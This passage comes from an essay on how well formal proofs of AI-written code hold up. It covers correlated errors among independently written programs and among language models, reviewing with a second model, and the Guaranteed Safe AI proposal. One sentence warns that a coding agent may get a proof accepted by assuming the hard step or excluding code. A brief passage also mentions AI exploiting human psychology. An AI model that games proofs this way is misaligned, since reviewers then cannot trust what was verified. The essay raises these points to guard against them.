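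If an independent programmer reads the requirement correctly, their code will often conflict with a wrong specification, and the proof will fail. If the same author wrote both the specification and the code, close to 100% of that author's misreadings may appear in both, and the proof will not detect them.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The classic evidence on whether separate authors make independent mistakes comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a computer takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that the versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one written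 specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

The versions were good. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would also give the chance that several versions fail together:

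P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

At the observed failure rates, this predicts about 126 inputs on which at least two versions fail, but there were 1,255. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For example, each program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0° or 180°. More than one programmer handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson didn't blame any of the shared faults on the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. The shared faults occurred at both universities, so the choice of university doesn't explain them either.

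*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures to the code. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that some parts of the problem were harder than others. Other errors looked unrelated but still made programs fail on the same inputs, because certain special cases caused difficulty in several parts of the solution. A reviewer who avoids the author's exact mistake may therefore still go wrong on the same unusual input.

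A second version can still be useful. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that groups of three versions failed on about 40 inputs per million, compared with 700 for a single version. Voting therefore removed about 94% of the failures, but if the versions had failed independently, only about one failure per million inputs would have remained.

They were replying mainly to Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method, who blamed the result on a casual development process. But a later NASA-led experiment used a process close to the one he favoured, and failures among its 20 versions were also dependent.

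### The same experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI agents from several companies. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed all 200 tests, and 27 of those programs never failed on a new set of a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

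The other 21 programs form 210 pairs. In 121 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those 121, the two programs came from different agent systems. Changing the programming language didn't prevent these shared failures.

Under the specification, each program had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The most common mistake, made by many agents, was to calculate the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), that circle has a radius of 2.5, but a circle of radius 2 can contain them. If the given radius is 2.2, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't. An agent that also made this mistake in a formal specification would get a valid proof that its faulty program meets that specification.

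Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the average before voting would have been about 173. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

### How often different models make the same mistake

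*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five, the share was 24%. Varying the prompt made almost no difference.

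The overlap was greater on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is a concern for specifications, whose errors often involve empty lists, repeated items and other unusual inputs. When the researchers examined some of the faults by hand, they found that 34 programs for one problem failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. Two reviewers can similarly raise different objections to a specification after making the same wrong assumption about it.

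*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many more models on multiple-choice questions. On a test with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another test, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even if different companies had made them.

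Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse for accuracy, with stronger models failing in more distinctive ways. But they counted two programs as overlapping if both failed the same test, whatever their output, while Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers. An accurate model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors may come mostly from questions with a tempting wrong answer or an official answer that is wrong. The programs in the Nogueira study came mostly from small or older models, so it is still unclear whether the same holds for the strongest current ones.

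Neither study supports multiplying error rates. If two models each miss 20% of specification errors, nobody can assume that only 4% get past both.

Majority votes are also a poor way to settle disagreements between models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so in about nine-tenths of the cases where the vote was wrong, some model had the right answer. When models disagree about a specification, it makes more sense to ask someone who knows the requirement.

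### A second draft, a second model or a human reader

The easiest check is to have the same model review its work in a new session. This can help when the original error was a lapse. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 pieces of their own code that contained proven security flaws, and they identified 70 as vulnerable. Evidently the models could detect these flaws but hadn't avoided them when writing the code. However, the models were prompted specifically about security, and all the code was vulnerable, so the result doesn't show how often they would raise false alarms. A second review also won't catch a misread requirement if the model interprets the sentence the same way again.

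Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared a second review by the same model with one by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. One fresh review by Opus found 56 of the 150 errors. A second review by Opus found 8 more, while a second review by GPT-5.4 found 29 more.

GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors and 69% of those that Claude had missed. The two models therefore tended to miss the same errors, though GPT-5.4 still caught 31% of the ones Claude missed. Part of the benefit of combining them probably came from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as one review by each model. The experiment was small, an automatic rule matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and the combination reported here was among the most successful.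 The result supports using a different and capable model for the second review, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Reviewers also need to see the original request. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that an AI reviewer that sees only the code can check it only against itself. A reviewer given the code and the formal specification but not the request can only confirm that the two match, which the proof has already established.

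A separately written second specification is a stronger check than a review, because its author hasn't seen the first one. A verifier can then try to prove the two equivalent, and the user can decide what should happen on any input where they differ. Knight and Leveson mention an early project that compared two formal specifications this way before anyone wrote the programs. In another project they mention, one person wrote the specifications in three languages, and they called that independence "syntactic only". That description would also fit one model writing the same specification in Dafny and then in Lean.

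Human readers make some of the same mistakes as models. Many students misread the university's rule about "colleagues" in the same way as GPT-5. The restaurant owner caught the problem with refunds because of a fact the models lacked, and an engineer who knew only what the prompt contained would also have missed it.

There is some evidence from forecasting that people differ more in their errors than models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But forecasting is very different from reading a specification, and nobody seems to have measured how often people and a second model miss the same errors in AI-written specifications.

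Human readers would do well to write down a few examples before they see the draft, because someone who starts with the model's explanation may adopt its reading without noticing. They should also look carefully for what the draft omits. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of specifications written in Lean, found that Claude's errors of meaning were more often missing constraints than wrong statements.

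Published test answers are another independent check. One of Philipp's agents wrote an encryption routine that always encoded two bits at a time, which is correct only for the smallest version of the standard. The proofs succeeded, and the routine passed the official tests for that version. Only the official tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

### If AI makes proofs cheap

Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist, and Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, are among those who expect AI to make formal verification routine. Proofs already take less time and money to produce. Philipp's encryption and SSH programs took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in fees across three projects. Philipp estimates that one of these projects, which took about six hours of supervision, would have taken a junior developer six weeks.

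Making proofs easier to produce removes implementation faults from far more software, but it doesn't by itself improve the specifications. Ma and colleagues' agent resolved more issues only when the researchers gave it a correct specification. Part of that gain came from the agent learning which functions to change, but an average of 6.9 percentage points did not.

*AI for software engineering* (2025), which is optimistic about combining AI with proof, acknowledges that AI can invent things in specifications as well as in code. It recommends writing a little of the specification and a little of the program, trying to verify them, and correcting either or both when the proof fails. Many engineers work this way, and it is efficient. But an AI agent that decides which one to correct can produce a specification that doesn't match the requirement, so someone with access to the requirement should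 approve each change to the specification. An agent may also get a proof accepted by assuming the difficult step or excluding some code, so reviewers should check for both.

Cheap proof can still help indirectly. If teams can get a second specification for a few euros instead of several weeks of work, they can afford to compare two. Philipp suggests having independent agents work from the same standard, and would like standards bodies to publish machine-readable specifications. Official specifications would prevent many misreadings by individual teams, although an error in one would affect everybody who used it.

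### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending proof from software to what an AI system does in the world. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, as long as the world model is right.

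In the notation E, S ⊢ R, the world model is E and the safety specification takes the place of R. The proposal therefore covers the step from S to R, which a program proof leaves out.

The world model doesn't have to be complete. Where possible, it should allow for everything the world might do and some things it might not, so that a guarantee that holds in the model also holds in reality. Take a robot vehicle that moves at 10 metres per second. Its stopping distance is

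d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the model allows any friction of 0.3 or more, the vehicle always stops within about 17 metres. On ice with a friction of 0.1, it needs 51. The mathematics is correct in both cases, but somebody had to think of ice.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because its supporters still have to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer them to spend the time listing threats and addressing them directly. The objection is right that the difficulty moves to the world model, but it undervalues writing the assumptions down. A team can inspect and monitor a written assumption about friction much more easily than one that exists only in an engineer's head.

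Andrew Dickson's objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is harder to answer. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Dickson also said the supporters believe in failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that this misrepresents them, because a safety specification can contain probabilities and they aim for a known limit on the risk.

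That corrects the description of the proposal, but a limit on risk still depends on the model. Let b be the proved limit on the probability of harm if the world model is adequate, and q the probability that it isn't. Then

P(harm) ≤ b + q

If b is one in a million and q is 1%, the overall limit is just over 1%, and improving the proof will hardly change it. The value of q has to come from evidence outside the proof.

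A team might hope to make q very small by having several AI models build world models separately and multiplying their error rates. This assumes that the models' errors are independent, the assumption that Knight and Leveson tested. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. A billion hours of operation, for example, is about 114,000 years.

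Young argues from information theory, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, that any specification of an ambiguous external concept such as harm must be incomplete. A system can therefore be proved to meet its safety specification and still cause a kind of harm that the specification omits. If one AI model drafted the safety specification, the world model and the system's plan, all three may omit the same thing, much as the restaurant's emulator and its payment code contained the same misreading of Finix.

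*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, discusses AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anyone would model human psychology conservatively or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The commenter also asked how much economically valuable work would remain if people used such systems only for tasks whose results they can verify.

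Limiting proofs to narrow properties is probably the best reply to these objections. Another commenter doubted most of the plan but thought the part about making software more secure was worth keeping. A property such as "this library never writes outside its memory", like those in the 123-library project, needs no definition of harm, and its environment is a computer rather than a city or a patient. Young proposes similarly narrow safety limits that physical mechanisms enforce. For example, a stop can keep a robot arm inside a marked area without any theory of how the arm might harm someone.

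Even proofs of narrow properties depend on assumptions, as the seL4 cache fault showed, and they don't cover most kinds of harm. An AI system running on perfectly secure software can still give a patient the wrong dose. The critics are right to doubt general guarantees against harm, but their arguments are much weaker against proofs about software.

### How to state the guarantee

"Formally verified" tells a customer very little. An adequate statement gives the exact property, the assumptions, who wrote and who checked the specification, and what the proof didn't cover. Philipp comes close to this by listing everything the project's proofs take for granted. For the SSH program, the statement could look like this:

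| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Property | For every input that meets the stated preconditions, the verified code causes no overflow, no access outside an array and no reading of uninitialised data. |
| Assumptions | The compiler translates the code correctly. The unverified code for network connections and random numbers behaves as described. The proof tools work. |
| Author of the specification | An AI agent, running GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, which also wrote the code. |
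| Checks on the specification | A person reviewed it against the standard. Tests with OpenSSH exposed one error in the derivation of keys. |
| Not covered | Whether the program follows the SSH standard, whether the protocol logic is secure, and whether timing reveals secrets. |

A buyer who reads only the first row might be content. The last row shows that the proof would permit the swapped values.

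The entries about authors and reviewers help a reader judge how many blind spots the two may share. These entries should name the models and versions, because two products with different names may run the same model. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that public records rarely show which model a product uses, and recommends recording the model versions, the reason for each review and any human involvement. It would also help to know whether the reviewer saw the original requirement and whether anyone changed the specification after a proof failed.

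The assumptions need to be specific enough to check. An engineer can compare "horizontal velocity stays below this value" with a flight plan, but "the hardware works correctly" is too vague to be useful. The statement should also identify the code version and the date the checker last accepted the complete proof, since a project can later change its software, hardware or landing site.

The list of what the proof doesn't cover can never be complete, but it can include the important things a customer would otherwise assume are covered. For example, if a payment system has been proved never to crash, the list can include whether it charges the right amount.
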